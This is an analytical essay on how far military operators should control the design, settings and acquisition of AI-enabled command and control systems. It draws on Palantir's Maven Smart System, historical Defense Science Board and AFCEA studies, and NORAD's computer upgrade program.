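# Operator authority over the configuration and acquisition of military AI systems

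## Who operates, who buys and who builds

Armed forces plan and direct operations through command and control (C2) systems, which are the people, procedures, communications and software through which a commander follows events and gives orders. Much of the software now contains artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks possible targets and answers questions in ordinary English. The operators of such a system are the people in military units who use it in operations, including the commander who makes decisions with it. Operators rarely choose the system themselves; a government office signs the contract, a company usually writes the software, and other officials judge whether the product is fit for use. Operator authority is the say that operators have in those choices, from the first description of what a system must do to its settings during an operation.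 How much say they should have is an old question in military procurement, and AI adds difficulties of its own.

The soldiers who operate a military AI system have usually neither bought nor built it. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a May 2026 exercise in Morocco in which staff in an operations centre in Agadir, hundreds of miles from a mock battlefield, used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American data company Palantir. They could query its data in plain English. Military and industry sources told CBS News that this part of Maven relied on Claude, a large language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce text of its own) from the AI company Anthropic. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A human approved the target and ordered the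 artillery to fire. The soldiers at the screens had not bought or built Maven, and Palantir had added Claude to it.

### What the Maven Smart System is

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply AI to drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it as the main industrial partner. The project led to a software platform called the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the platform gathers many streams of intelligence onto one map, and the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which find objects in images, put a yellow box around a possible target. The user can select the box, compare the weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order a strike and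 watch the result. In a further layer, users can query the data with language models, upload documents for analysis and build small functions without writing code.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that Maven had over 50,000 users. This official count is safer than CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000, which CSIS projected from Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) also credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, though this claim comes from the office that runs Maven.

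Even Maven's ownership, which directly affects who can change the system, is a little unclear. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, calls Maven a government-owned platform that Palantir developed. In a demonstration reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Stanley called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product", which normally means that the supplier runs and updates the software and the customer pays for access.

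### What each party knows, wants and answers for

Operators know the task and the conditions in which they do it, but they seldom know how a developer trained a model or what the contract allows. They want a system that works when they need it, and they answer for what they do with it. "I would never be comfortable delegating the decision that I hold as an officer," one soldier in Morocco told CBS News. Palantir, which builds such systems, also says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report. Responsibility for a bad strike therefore falls first on people who had little control over what the system showed them.

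An operational command is the headquarters that employs forces and their systems. The United States has eleven combatant commands, including Central Command. They fight and are responsible for campaigns, while the military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) recruit, train and equip. CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) records a discussion that year in which Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that the commands provide real users and realistic environments for evaluating technology. She looked for products that could arrive within 12 months, or 24 for something exceptional. Alex Miller, chief technology officer for the Army's chief of staff, gave examples of problems that laboratories miss, such as sand blowing into moving parts and condensation forming in computers when a unit in the Pacific switches them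 off. The services also have to think about who will maintain a product years later.

The acquirer is the government office that contracts for a system and manages its cost, schedule and delivery. It knows the budget, the law and what the supplier promised. It wants a product that many units can use and that the government can afford to keep. It answers to the department's leaders and to Congress for how the money is spent.

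The developer builds and updates the system and is accountable for delivering what its contract requires. It knows how the software works internally and has commercial reasons to remain the supplier. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop, in *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), that making Maven the military's central C2 platform would lock Palantir in for a decade. An AI system often has several developers. Palantir integrates Maven, other companies supply the language models, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, has produced computer-vision models for the program. Quite possibly, none of them knows how the whole system behaves.

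An independent tester measures a system's performance and has no stake in its sale. American services have their own operational test agencies, and the law also provides for a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. Testers know how a system performed under test conditions. They are responsible for reporting their findings honestly, and someone else usually decides what to do about them.

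These roles overlap in practice. Stanley lists several tools that his office and US European Command developed together, and a staff officer who builds a function inside Maven is acting as a developer.

### From a stated need to an update

The American rules for this sequence changed in 2025. For 22 years, a joint process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System had reviewed what each service said it required. A memo of 20 August 2025 ordered the Pentagon to abolish it within 120 days and made the services responsible for setting requirements again, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reports. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which used to validate those requirements, now ranks the main operational problems of the joint force. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition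 reform memo* (2025) lists its members as the vice chiefs of the services, under the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with no combatant commander among them. The replacement process took effect on 15 January 2026, according to MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of official slides.

In *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg makes a new board the department's "single decision forum" for matching funds to the joint problems ranked most pressing. He and the vice chairman chair the board, which can recommend spending from a dedicated reserve.

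A second memo, dated 7 November 2025, reorganised the Defense Acquisition System and renamed it the Warfighting Acquisition System, as Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) explains. The central figure is now the portfolio acquisition executive, an official in charge of a group of related programs. Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* describes the executive's powers: authority over contracting, engineering and testing staff, some freedom to move funds, and the right to make "requirements trades", which means giving up one feature to deliver another sooner. The services have two years to bring their programs under such executives, so the old and new arrangements will coexist for a while. The Air Force has already appointed one for command, control and battle management, as Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime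 footing* notes. An operator who wants a feature in a future C2 system must therefore persuade a service to require it, and the portfolio executive may still trade it away.

Maven has taken a less regular path, which makes it easier to see who decides what.

Maven was meant to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video, but the Pentagon's leaders chose that problem and set up the project. A May 2024 contract provided up to $480 million over five years and at first covered five combatant commands. A year later officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. His memo moved management from NGA to Stanley's office and put all the contracts under an existing Army agreement. When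 DefenseScoop asked the eleven combatant commands about the order, four confirmed receiving it. Northern Command said it was helping to plan the transition. Nothing public suggests that any command could have refused.

Operators had more influence over development than an organisation chart would show. The Maven team placed engineers beside users to study how they worked, an Army corps shaped much of the product in its exercises, and Stanley says his teams have met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

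Testing and acceptance are the hardest steps to follow from outside. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", but public accounts of his memo do not describe the tests. The memo also moved the post of authorizing official from NGA to the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate. An authorizing official accepts the risk of running a system on a military network, which is mainly a security risk. That approval does not establish that a model can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. Operational acceptance, the decision that a delivered system is fit for use, is separate. The commands seem to have made that decision largely by using Maven, first in exercises and then in war.

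Use of Maven is still spreading. Since 1 October 2026, a service-wide licence has allowed anyone assigned to a Marine Corps command to get an account on the networks open to that command. The earlier licence covered only selected units and one secret-level network. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps encourages each command to name someone to lead Maven's introduction. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

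Maven's formal status is less settled. In August the Pentagon had a new program director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, and an official told DefenseScoop that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). Public reports do not show whether Maven met the September deadline.

The Pentagon's leadership ordered the largest known update of 2026, the removal of Claude, after falling out with Anthropic over the limits the company set on its use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites several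 people who said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using it a week before announcing in October that it had stopped. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, while Michael was defending his own policy. In Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, names models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements.

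Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. That may be true, but he was describing their reaction to a change his department had already ordered.

### How an AI component differs from other software

Replacing a model matters more than replacing, say, a database, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In conventional software, a programmer might write a rule that sounds an alarm when an aircraft comes within 50 kilometres. If the alarm fails, an engineer can look for the faulty line. To make a computer-vision model recognise missile launchers, developers give it many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The model's behaviour depends on which pictures they used. Engineers can learn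 little from the code about how it will perform on other kinds of pictures, so somebody has to test it on them.

Such a model produces scores rather than yes-or-no answers, and the system reports or acts on a detection only when its score is above a set threshold. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance of being right, though it is often misread that way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. With the threshold at 0.5, it reports 90 launchers and 400 other objects, so fewer than one report in five is right. With the threshold at 0.9, it reports 60 launchers and 20 other objects, so three reports in four are right, but it misses 40 launchers. A staff that wants to warn a convoy may reasonably prefer the lower threshold, but one choosing what to bomb should want the higher threshold and other evidence as well.

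A detector's performance also depends on where and when it is used. In a region where only 10 of 10,000 objects are launchers, the same detector, still set at 0.5 and with the same error rates as before, will report 9 launchers and about 400 other things, so only about 2 reports in 100 will be right. The error rates would probably change too, since the ground, the light and the local trucks differ from those in the training pictures. To allow for such differences, Stanley wants regional computing centres where staff can adjust models to the equipment of the Indo-Pacific or the dialects that Central Command intercepts. If an enemy repaints its vehicles or builds decoys, a detector that did well in spring does worse in autumn without any error message.

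Language models raise the problem in another form. According to CSIS, developers train them on broad collections of web text, books and code, whereas a computer-vision model often learns one specific task. Language models answer in fluent sentences, usually without a confidence score, and a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. Replacing the model can also change what staff read, even if the interface stays the same.

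### Four kinds of say

Operators can have a say over development, money, acceptance and configuration. Development covers which problem a developer works on first, which features it builds and which data it uses. Money includes the choice of supplier and the power to stop paying one. Configuration is used broadly here to mean any choice after delivery that changes how a system behaves, from an alert threshold to a new workflow or a different model. By that definition, the removal of Claude was a change of configuration, though no operator made it.

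Each kind of authority varies in strength, which is easiest to judge by what happens when the operator disagrees. If the acquirer or developer must listen but may go ahead anyway, the operator is a consultant. More than a dozen defence contractors collected soldiers' opinions at the exercise in Morocco, and all of them remained free to ignore those opinions. If the work cannot go ahead without the operator's agreement, the operator holds a veto, which can stop a bad product without ensuring a good one. The operator is the decision-maker if the operator's own choice stands.

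Official language tends to blur these, and "user-driven" can describe any of them. Units also have an informal veto, because they can choose not to use a tool. US Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that Maven is one of several tools it uses, and a command in that position could do without Maven, with some difficulty. That becomes harder as Maven replaces the alternatives, so the informal veto can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

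The four kinds also interfere with one another. Suppose a tester measures the detector in the example above at a threshold of 0.9, and an acceptance authority approves it based on those results. A unit then lowers the threshold to 0.5 because the detector is missing launchers. The unit may have good reasons, and it may know its area far better than the tester did. But it is now using a system that reports twenty times as many wrong objects as the one that passed the test.

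## The arguments for giving operators a say

A unit may be right to lower a detector's threshold below the one testers used. The two arguments for letting the unit decide are that operators may know things about their work that nobody else knows, and that they may deserve control because they are responsible for the result. People often conflate the two, but the arguments have different weaknesses and can support giving control to different people. For example, an analyst may know most about how a system fails, even though the commander is responsible for the strike.

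### The argument from knowledge

The Defense Science Board's *Command and Control Systems Management* (1978) gives an early and unusually full version of the argument from knowledge. The Board is a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and its task force on command and control (C2) included executives from Bell Laboratories, IBM and TRW as well as retired senior officers. William Perry, then the Pentagon's research chief, had asked whether the rules for buying weapons suited C2 systems. The task force concluded that they did not. It found that the technology was largely available, and that the harder problems were deciding what a system should do and organising the people and money to build it.

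Its reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Nobody can fully specify in advance what a C2 system should do.
2. Commands need different things, and their needs change.
3. Users discover those needs before anyone else does.
4. Users can turn what they discover into sound changes.

If all four claims hold, users who can change their system will end up with a better system than users who must accept what they are given. The task force argued at some length that needs are hard to specify and vary between commands, but it left the claims about what users can learn and do largely implicit.

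A buyer can specify a missile by its range and accuracy, but a C2 system has to meet demands that a commander thinks up during a battle, work with imperfect information and lose performance gradually when damaged. The task force noted that words like "robustness" and "adaptability" are hard to turn into numbers that a designer can work to. Performance also depends on the commander's stress and the state of the staff, which system designers seldom study. The *Command & Control (C2) Systems Acquisition Study* (1982), by a team from member companies of the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association (AFCEA), an industry body, added that users' ability to describe their needs depends on the automation they have already used. A requirement they write before using a system is therefore partly a guess.

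This premise can easily become an excuse, since a sponsor who cannot say what a system should do also cannot show that it has failed. AFCEA dealt with the problem by listing conditions under which a C2 program would not need special treatment. A program had to meet all of them, including definite requirements, little expected change and acceptance criteria that outsiders could apply objectively. By that test, the premise is true of many C2 systems but false of some, so someone has to check each system.

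It is hard to dispute that commands have different needs. The task force pointed to each command's mission, geography and "commander's style", and AFCEA added changes in the threat, in doctrine and in the rules of engagement. Style is the doubtful item, because commanders move on after a few years and their successors may want something else. AFCEA replied that C2 systems are "mind extenders", which makes the commander part of the system, so software that does not suit the commander works badly. That is a fair reason to change a display or the layout of a report, but a poor one to change how the system defines a target, because other headquarters rely on the definition.

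Users are plausibly the first to learn of a system's faults because they meet them in their daily work, while its designers often sit in another organisation and another place. The two groups also lack a common vocabulary, as the task force noted, and much is therefore lost when users write down their needs. The services usually let some other headquarters speak for users. AFCEA called such bodies "surrogate users" and reserved "real user" for the commander and staff who would use the system in combat. A surrogate can reconcile the wishes of many units and keep one unit's views from dominating, but AFCEA held that it cannot reproduce how a particular staff thinks.

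Admiral Train, one of the most senior real users whom AFCEA's team met, disagreed. He headed both the Atlantic Fleet and the joint Atlantic Command, and he thought Vice Admiral Gordon Nagler's office in Washington could define the Navy's C2 requirements. Nagler had commanded a battle group, and Train saw no need for his own commanders to take part day by day. The team thought Train held this view because he was speaking as a fleet commander, and argued that a single service serves joint commands poorly. The team may be right, but someone who has recently done the job can still stand in for those doing it now, at least until the job changes.

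The task force offered little support for the claim that users can turn what they learn into sound changes. Noticing that a map misleads the staff is different from knowing how to repair the software behind it. AFCEA was franker about this, and listed what users would need:

- some education in what computers can and cannot do
- a small, technically qualified group within the command
- a team from the developer, the tester and the surrogate user working alongside
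- somewhere to try changes, in some cases away from the live system
- modest funds for local experiments
- simulations of wartime conditions, where exercises cannot reproduce them

It said that without such resources the approach "will not work well, and may not work at all". It also warned that users like quick fixes, and that a commander may improve the work of one headquarters but harm the wider mission. So even the strongest advocates of user influence thought users needed a good deal of help to make good changes.

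### Freedom within limits

The 1978 task force wanted users involved from the first identification of a need, through design and testing, to changes in the field. It also wanted each major command to have its own staff and money for maintaining, modernising and adapting its systems, and suggested an annual budget of "perhaps 10%" of the systems' invested value. At that rate, a command would spend as much on this work over a decade as the systems had originally cost. The task force did not explain the figure.

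The money came with freedom for operators to modify systems "within specified limits" set by a central authority. A draft directive attached to the report showed how this might work. After laboratory trials, the developers would hand a system to the using command, whose own personnel would tailor it under the stresses of field operations. Later changes would also be made in the field where circumstances allowed, with help from a central agency. The using command or another part of the department would decide whether to deploy the system, in consultation with that agency.

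The task force paired local freedom with a central agency because command and control systems have to exchange information. Suppose one command changes its software to give unidentified aircraft a new code, which makes the display clearer for its own staff. A neighbouring headquarters' system receives the same data, does not recognise the code and drops those aircraft from the map. Each system works as its owners intended, and the fault is in the exchange between them, where neither staff is likely to look. People who move between units would also have to learn each local version.

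The agency would therefore set standards for the connections between systems, act as architect for those that crossed service boundaries and see that realistic exercises tested them. It would not operate or maintain the systems or approve requirements. The task force expected people to move between the agency and the commands, so that each learned how the other worked. Local freedom and central standards support each other in this design, because a command can safely rearrange its own displays only if somebody has worked out which parts of the system other people depend on.

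In his covering letter, the Board's chairman endorsed the recommendations but thought the draft directive did too little to allow for continuous software changes during a system's life. He also preferred to enlarge the existing Defense Communications Agency rather than create a new one. He believed most of the task force wanted a new agency because they thought military communicators had never understood command and control.

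### Evolutionary acquisition

In March 1980 the Pentagon accepted much of this reasoning and made an evolutionary approach its policy for C2 systems. To find out whether programs were following the policy, AFCEA's team spoke to more than 200 people and examined over a dozen programs. It found that use of the approach was "spotty", partly because few people agreed on what it meant.

The team's definition of evolutionary acquisition has held up reasonably well. The buyer starts with a short statement of need and an architecture, a plan for fitting the parts together that leaves room for change. The developer quickly fields a "core", the smallest version that measurably improves users' ability to do their wartime job. Users' experience with the core determines the next increment. Several increments are usually under way at once. While a unit uses the core, a joint team tests the first addition,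 users and developers define the second, and officials seek money for the third.

In evolutionary acquisition, nobody can properly specify the later stages until someone has used the earlier ones, so users have more influence than they would in an ordinary upgrade plan. Many programs deliver in stages without being evolutionary in this sense. For example, an aircraft maker may plan a better radar for the second batch and know from the start exactly what the radar must do.

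AFCEA's evidence came mainly from its cases. Most of the failed programs had tried to meet a complete set of requirements in one effort. The failures included the Army's Tactical Operations System, the Navy's original Tactical Flag Command Center and an early computer program for NORAD, the North American air defence command. The most instructive case is the Air Force's attempt to automate its Tactical Air Control Center. The full version failed, and the Air Force cancelled it, but AFCEA classed a smaller version as a success. Users led the purchase of the smaller version, which borrowed parts of the failed program's software design. The team wrote that it had found no successful C2 system acquired in the traditional way.

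The comparison is suggestive, but the smaller system had less to do and could build on work that the larger program had already paid for, so it might have succeeded under any management. The other cases have the same problem, since the programs that gave users more influence also proceeded in smaller steps. Some of the team had worked on the programs they judged, and the team belonged to an industry that stood to gain. AFCEA acknowledged that increments after the first tend to go to the existing supplier without competition. It also cited a separate study of about 30 civilian decision-support systems, which likewise favoured starting small and letting use guide each revision. Together these are decent evidence for building in small steps and learning from users, but much weaker evidence for letting users decide, because nobody separated the effect of users' authority from the effect of smaller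 projects.

AFCEA also warned of a "potential for chaos" if systems evolved without an architecture. Each command might want local changes to its software, which would leave several versions in use at once. AFCEA therefore proposed strong central control over configuration, so its team also arrived at bounded freedom, though by a different route.

### What had changed by 1987

Nine years after the first report, the Pentagon asked for another, the Defense Science Board's *Command and Control Systems Management* (1987). The task force had the same chairman, Solomon Buchsbaum, and some of the same members, so it was partly judging what had become of its own advice. It reported "outstanding progress", mostly in systems for nuclear forces. Annual spending on command, control and communications had risen from $6.2 billion to about $22 billion. Commanders had "limited, but not insignificant, resources"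 for modifying their own systems, along with technical support and a larger part in planning. Guidance issued in February 1983 had adopted the main idea of the 1978 draft directive.

But program offices did not follow that guidance uniformly. Most commands lacked the people and money to use their new opportunities, and their staffs spent their time on immediate operations. Some could rely on a service or defence agency, as the Atlantic Command did on the Navy, but Southern Command had very little help. C2 specialists were scarce, and some people doing this work felt it put them in a career "backwater". The department as a whole still had no agreed architecture.

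The task force responded by proposing more freedom for commands in some respects and tighter limits in others. It said each command should have money and staff to develop its own system, with a small team to plan its architecture. But a command should change only the "command-unique parts", to protect security and the exchange of information, and should use its special funds only for urgent needs that the services were too slow to meet. The task force now asked for a "modest increase" in those funds instead of a tenth of the systems' value each year.

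These findings are weak evidence about whether bounded freedom works, because neither half of the 1978 design was fully in place. Commands were allowed to adapt their systems but often lacked the means, and the department had not finished deciding what the limits were. The findings are relevant to the claim that users can turn what they learn into sound changes, since many commands in 1987 could not have done so regardless of what they had learned.

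The report's best example of success supports the same conclusion. A 1978 exercise called Nifty Nugget led to a program to improve the system for planning force deployments, which ran from 1980 to 1985 and cost about $60 million. Operators' experience was essential, but a specialist agency, the Joint Deployment Agency, turned it into software through repeated exercises with the commands. The agency had its own evaluation staff inside the program.

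### The argument from responsibility

The other argument is that those who answer for an outcome should control what determines it, even if they are not especially well informed. Commanders answer for what their systems do in an operation, which depends heavily on earlier choices about design, data and settings. Either commanders should control those choices or somebody else should answer for them. Advocates of operator authority tend to forget the second option, which would mean, for example, not blaming commanders for a model's errors when they had no say in how it was trained.

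Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the principle a philosophical basis. To be morally responsible, a person needs autonomy, knowledge of the circumstances and the capability to act on a decision. Someone who was coerced or could not have foreseen the result does not meet this standard. A commander who takes a system as delivered and cannot tell what it will do seems to lack at least one of these requirements.

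AFCEA said that some users should also be "acquirers" who take the initiative in planning and design, exercise some control over a program's direction and pace, and bear direct responsibility for its results. Users with more influence would also bear more responsibility. AFCEA's team thought that users needed the least influence over software inside weapons and much more over the systems senior commanders use to plan and manage forces.

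Responsibility for a military system, though, rarely belongs to one person. The acquirer answers for the money and the developer for meeting the contract, so by the same principle each of them should control something too. The argument still holds, but it entitles operators to control only the part for which they answer, and that part is hard to separate from the others. If the detector in the earlier example misses a launcher at a threshold of 0.9, the developer can say that the unit should have chosen 0.5, the unit can say that a better model would have found the launcher at either setting, and both may be correct.

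A second objection is that operators already have enough control because they can decline to use a system they distrust, and that people who freely accept a tool also accept its faults. This is sometimes reasonable, but only if operators have a real alternative and honest information. Alternatives disappear when one platform replaces several older ones, as Maven has. Devitt compares the commander with a patient, whose consent means little if the doctor has left out the main risks, and argues that a commander who receives only part of the facts is not making a free choice. A commander who switches off a warning system is also answerable if an attack then comes without warning. At best, refusal lets operators reject a system, but gives them no say in how it is configured or what is acquired instead.

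The most serious difficulty is that operators can have a say in name only. An officer may approve a configuration without the time or training to assess it. Devitt uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame in a complex system as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Such a person has lost real control because their role in the system has shrunk, but still looks like the one who decided. Giving operators more formal authority can make this worse, because an officer who signs off on a configuration may be blamed for a fault that might otherwise have been attributed to the developer.

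The argument from responsibility therefore depends on the argument from knowledge. It can show that operators deserve control, but giving them authority they cannot use well only shifts blame onto them. Where that is likely, it is fairer to leave the decision, and the responsibility for it, with those who can make it competently.

### Advance control directives

To make such control real, Devitt suggests that the commander make the important decisions before the moment of action, in an advance control directive. A human who nominally supervises an autonomous system at that moment may contribute very little. Some systems, such as software that counters a cyberattack, act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as an uncrewed submarine on a long patrol, do so little for so long that nobody can stay attentive.

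A military directive would be modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. To prepare it, the commander would spend a long period working through scenarios with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. A simulation would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. The team would then write down which missions the system may carry out and in what conditions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and what records the system must keep. The directive would also state which functions are the manufacturer's responsibility and which behaviours the commander has authorised.

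This answers part of the objection from shared responsibility, because the parties settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. It also gives commanders a say while engineers are still working on the system. Devitt wants them to help develop the interface and to influence the system's limits and safeguards. The commander who signs would need intimate knowledge of the system, skill in reasoning about probabilities and the patience for many hours of simulation. More senior commanders could rely on a summary but would still accept ultimate responsibility for deployment, so the risk of nominal control moves up to them.

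Devitt admits that the medical precedent is less encouraging than it sounds. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence suggests that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients and doctors struggle to foresee the situations that arise, and a patient's condition can change quickly. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions for which planning is possible, and that a machine will not depart from the agreement. The first reply is a good one, but the second is less reassuring, because a machine that keeps to its instructions after the situation has changed may do the wrong thing.

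The proposal seems most promising for narrow tasks in predictable surroundings, such as Devitt's example of robots searching a tunnel for trapped miners. It comes from a philosopher and has not been tested in trials. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract, and concedes that the contract may not account for every unexpected behaviour.

### When authority moves into design

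Two articles from the National Defense University, which express only their authors' views, describe why the matter is becoming more pressing. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that human authority moves "upstream" as AI systems become more autonomous. With a simple analytical tool, the operator looks at the output and decides. A more capable system ranks and filters the options before the operator sees them. With greater autonomy still, people exert most of their influence when they design, program and authorise the system. Authority then spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who was responsible for a particular action.

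If this is right, operators who have a say only at the moment of use have less and less influence. That strengthens the premise that earlier choices determine the outcome and gives commanders who care about control a reason to seek influence over design. In their second article, Annett and Giordano count "upstream design authority" as a form of meaningful human involvement. They also propose fixed points at which a human must review the system's work, auditable records, and levels of autonomy that change with mission risk.

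The articles do not settle who should have this authority. An engineer at a software company who decides how a system ranks targets is human and has design authority. By the articles' definition, that might be enough for meaningful involvement, even if no operator took part. Operators gain nothing from the shift unless somebody brings them into design or lets them set the limits within which a system acts. The articles are also short essays that describe the effects on operators' thinking as "measurable" but report no measurements, so they are more useful as an account of a mechanism than as evidence of its size.

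### Which premises hold for AI

The argument from responsibility is still partly sound. Armed forces still expect officers to answer for strikes, whatever their other legal duties, and choices made during training and design matter more as systems do more by themselves. But officers now have less chance of controlling those choices. No corps commander will decide how a technology company trains a commercial language model. Commanders can reasonably ask to know what the model did badly in tests, to choose which tasks their staff use it for, and to stop using it. For other choices, it is often fairer to move responsibility to the people who made them.

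The two arguments also diverge as autonomy increases. AFCEA argued for user influence over software that helps a person to command. It saw less need for such influence where software is meant to take the person out of the process, as in the controls of a weapon. By Annett and Giordano's reasoning, the less an operator can do at the moment of action, the more the operator needs a say beforehand. Both arguments support giving operators a say over a planning tool, but they can differ on an autonomous drone, where a commander has a strong claim based on responsibility and perhaps only a modest one based on knowledge.

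For the argument from knowledge, it matters that some kinds of AI are harder to specify than others. A buyer can ask for a detector that finds 90 per cent of the launchers in a given set of pictures, a more precise requirement than the 1978 task force thought possible for C2, but it is hard to choose pictures that resemble what the detector will encounter in the next war. A language model that answers whatever the staff ask is much closer to the systems the task force had in mind, because nobody can list the questions in advance.

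Needs differ between commands, if only because launchers are rarer in some regions than in others. But this is a stronger argument for local settings than for local models, because a supplier that maintains one model for everyone can correct a fault once, while ten commands with ten models might each have to find it.

With AI systems, the claim that users learn of faults first is only partly true, because some errors are harder for users to notice than others. A soldier who checks a yellow box and finds a fuel truck learns that the detector made an error. If the detector misses a launcher, no box appears, and the staff may learn of the miss much later or never. An operator who sees many false alarms and no misses will be tempted to raise the threshold, which may be the wrong change. Annett and Giordano describe a related problem, in which staff learn about a decision's effects through the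 same data systems that informed the decision, so they infer the outcome without observing it. A developer who can compare records from several commands may notice some faults before any single unit does.

The weakest premise is that users can turn what they learn into sound changes. This was doubtful even for the software of the 1980s, and a trained model is harder to change safely because nobody can tell from its code what a change will do. If a unit retrains a detector on pictures of a new decoy, the detector may get worse at recognising vehicles it used to find. Rewording a language model's standing instructions can improve the answers that staff complained about and spoil others that nobody thought to check.

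A reasonable reply is that people can choose well between settings without understanding why they work. A unit with several hundred labelled pictures from its own area can run the detector at each threshold, count the false alarms and misses, and pick the setting that suits its task without knowing how the developer trained the model. To do this, it needs representative pictures, time to run the comparison and a way to restore the old setting, and the change must affect only that unit. Operators have a good claim to decide for themselves when these conditions hold. Otherwise, what they know still gives them a strong claim to be heard, and perhaps to stop using the system, but a much weaker claim to alter it.

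## Say over what is built

Operators who cannot safely alter a finished system may still be able to shape it while developers are building it. They can state a need, approve a design or work beside the developers. Suppose a unit wants software that finds missile launchers in drone video. The unit states a need when it tells the acquirer that its analysts must find launchers parked under trees, at dusk, within ten minutes. It approves a design if the developer cannot start work until the unit agrees to the design, such as a detector that runs on a laptop without a network. It works beside the developers if an engineer sits with its analysts, watches them dismiss false alarms and changes the software that week.

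When operators state a need, it is easy to ignore because other people decide what to do about it. If their approval is required, they can veto a design, but they have to decide before anyone has tried it. Operators who work beside developers may have no formal authority, yet this can have the most effect because most decisions about software are too small to reach a committee.

### NORAD and the standard computers

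A command can describe its needs accurately for years and still get the wrong system. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of missile attack on North America, opened its command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1966 and almost immediately began planning better computers for it. The upgrade program, called 427M, had one part to process missile warnings, one to track objects in space, and one to handle messages between NORAD, its sensors and other command posts.

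*The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson 2000) describes two conditions that Defence Secretary Melvin Laird set when he approved the program. The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, in Massachusetts, would manage it. NORAD would have to use the standard computers and software that the Pentagon was buying for its Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS), which linked national leaders with commands around the world. Standard computers were appealing because the President and the Joint Chiefs needed compatible equipment, direct links and common data formats, according to an evaluation of WWMCCS by GAO, Congress's audit office.

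NORAD concluded that the standard machines would not be good enough. It had asked for a large scientific computer to track objects in space, but the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs overrode its protests and chose the Honeywell 6080, which Pearson calls essentially a business machine. The standard software collected jobs and ran them in batches, whereas a warning centre has to process each radar report as it arrives. Programmers therefore had to write extra, more complicated routines to make the machines respond in time. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) put the cost of this work at nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of NORAD's resources for software.

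The computers also lacked capacity. NORAD had to put off 49 missile-warning requirements that its deputy commander for operations considered essential to the command centre's work. It had planned to track every object in space with highly accurate calculations, but had to use less accurate ones for most of the 4,000 or more objects.

NORAD was also far from the people who managed the program. Eight contractors and four Air Force contracting offices shared the work, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times for the program office or its manager to move from Massachusetts to Colorado Springs, without success. Program management moved in 1975, but the division kept control of the contracts in Massachusetts. Two years later, an independent Air Force review requested by the commander recommended a single contracting manager, but the division rejected the idea.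 NORAD then signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that in effect duplicated one the division already had with the company.

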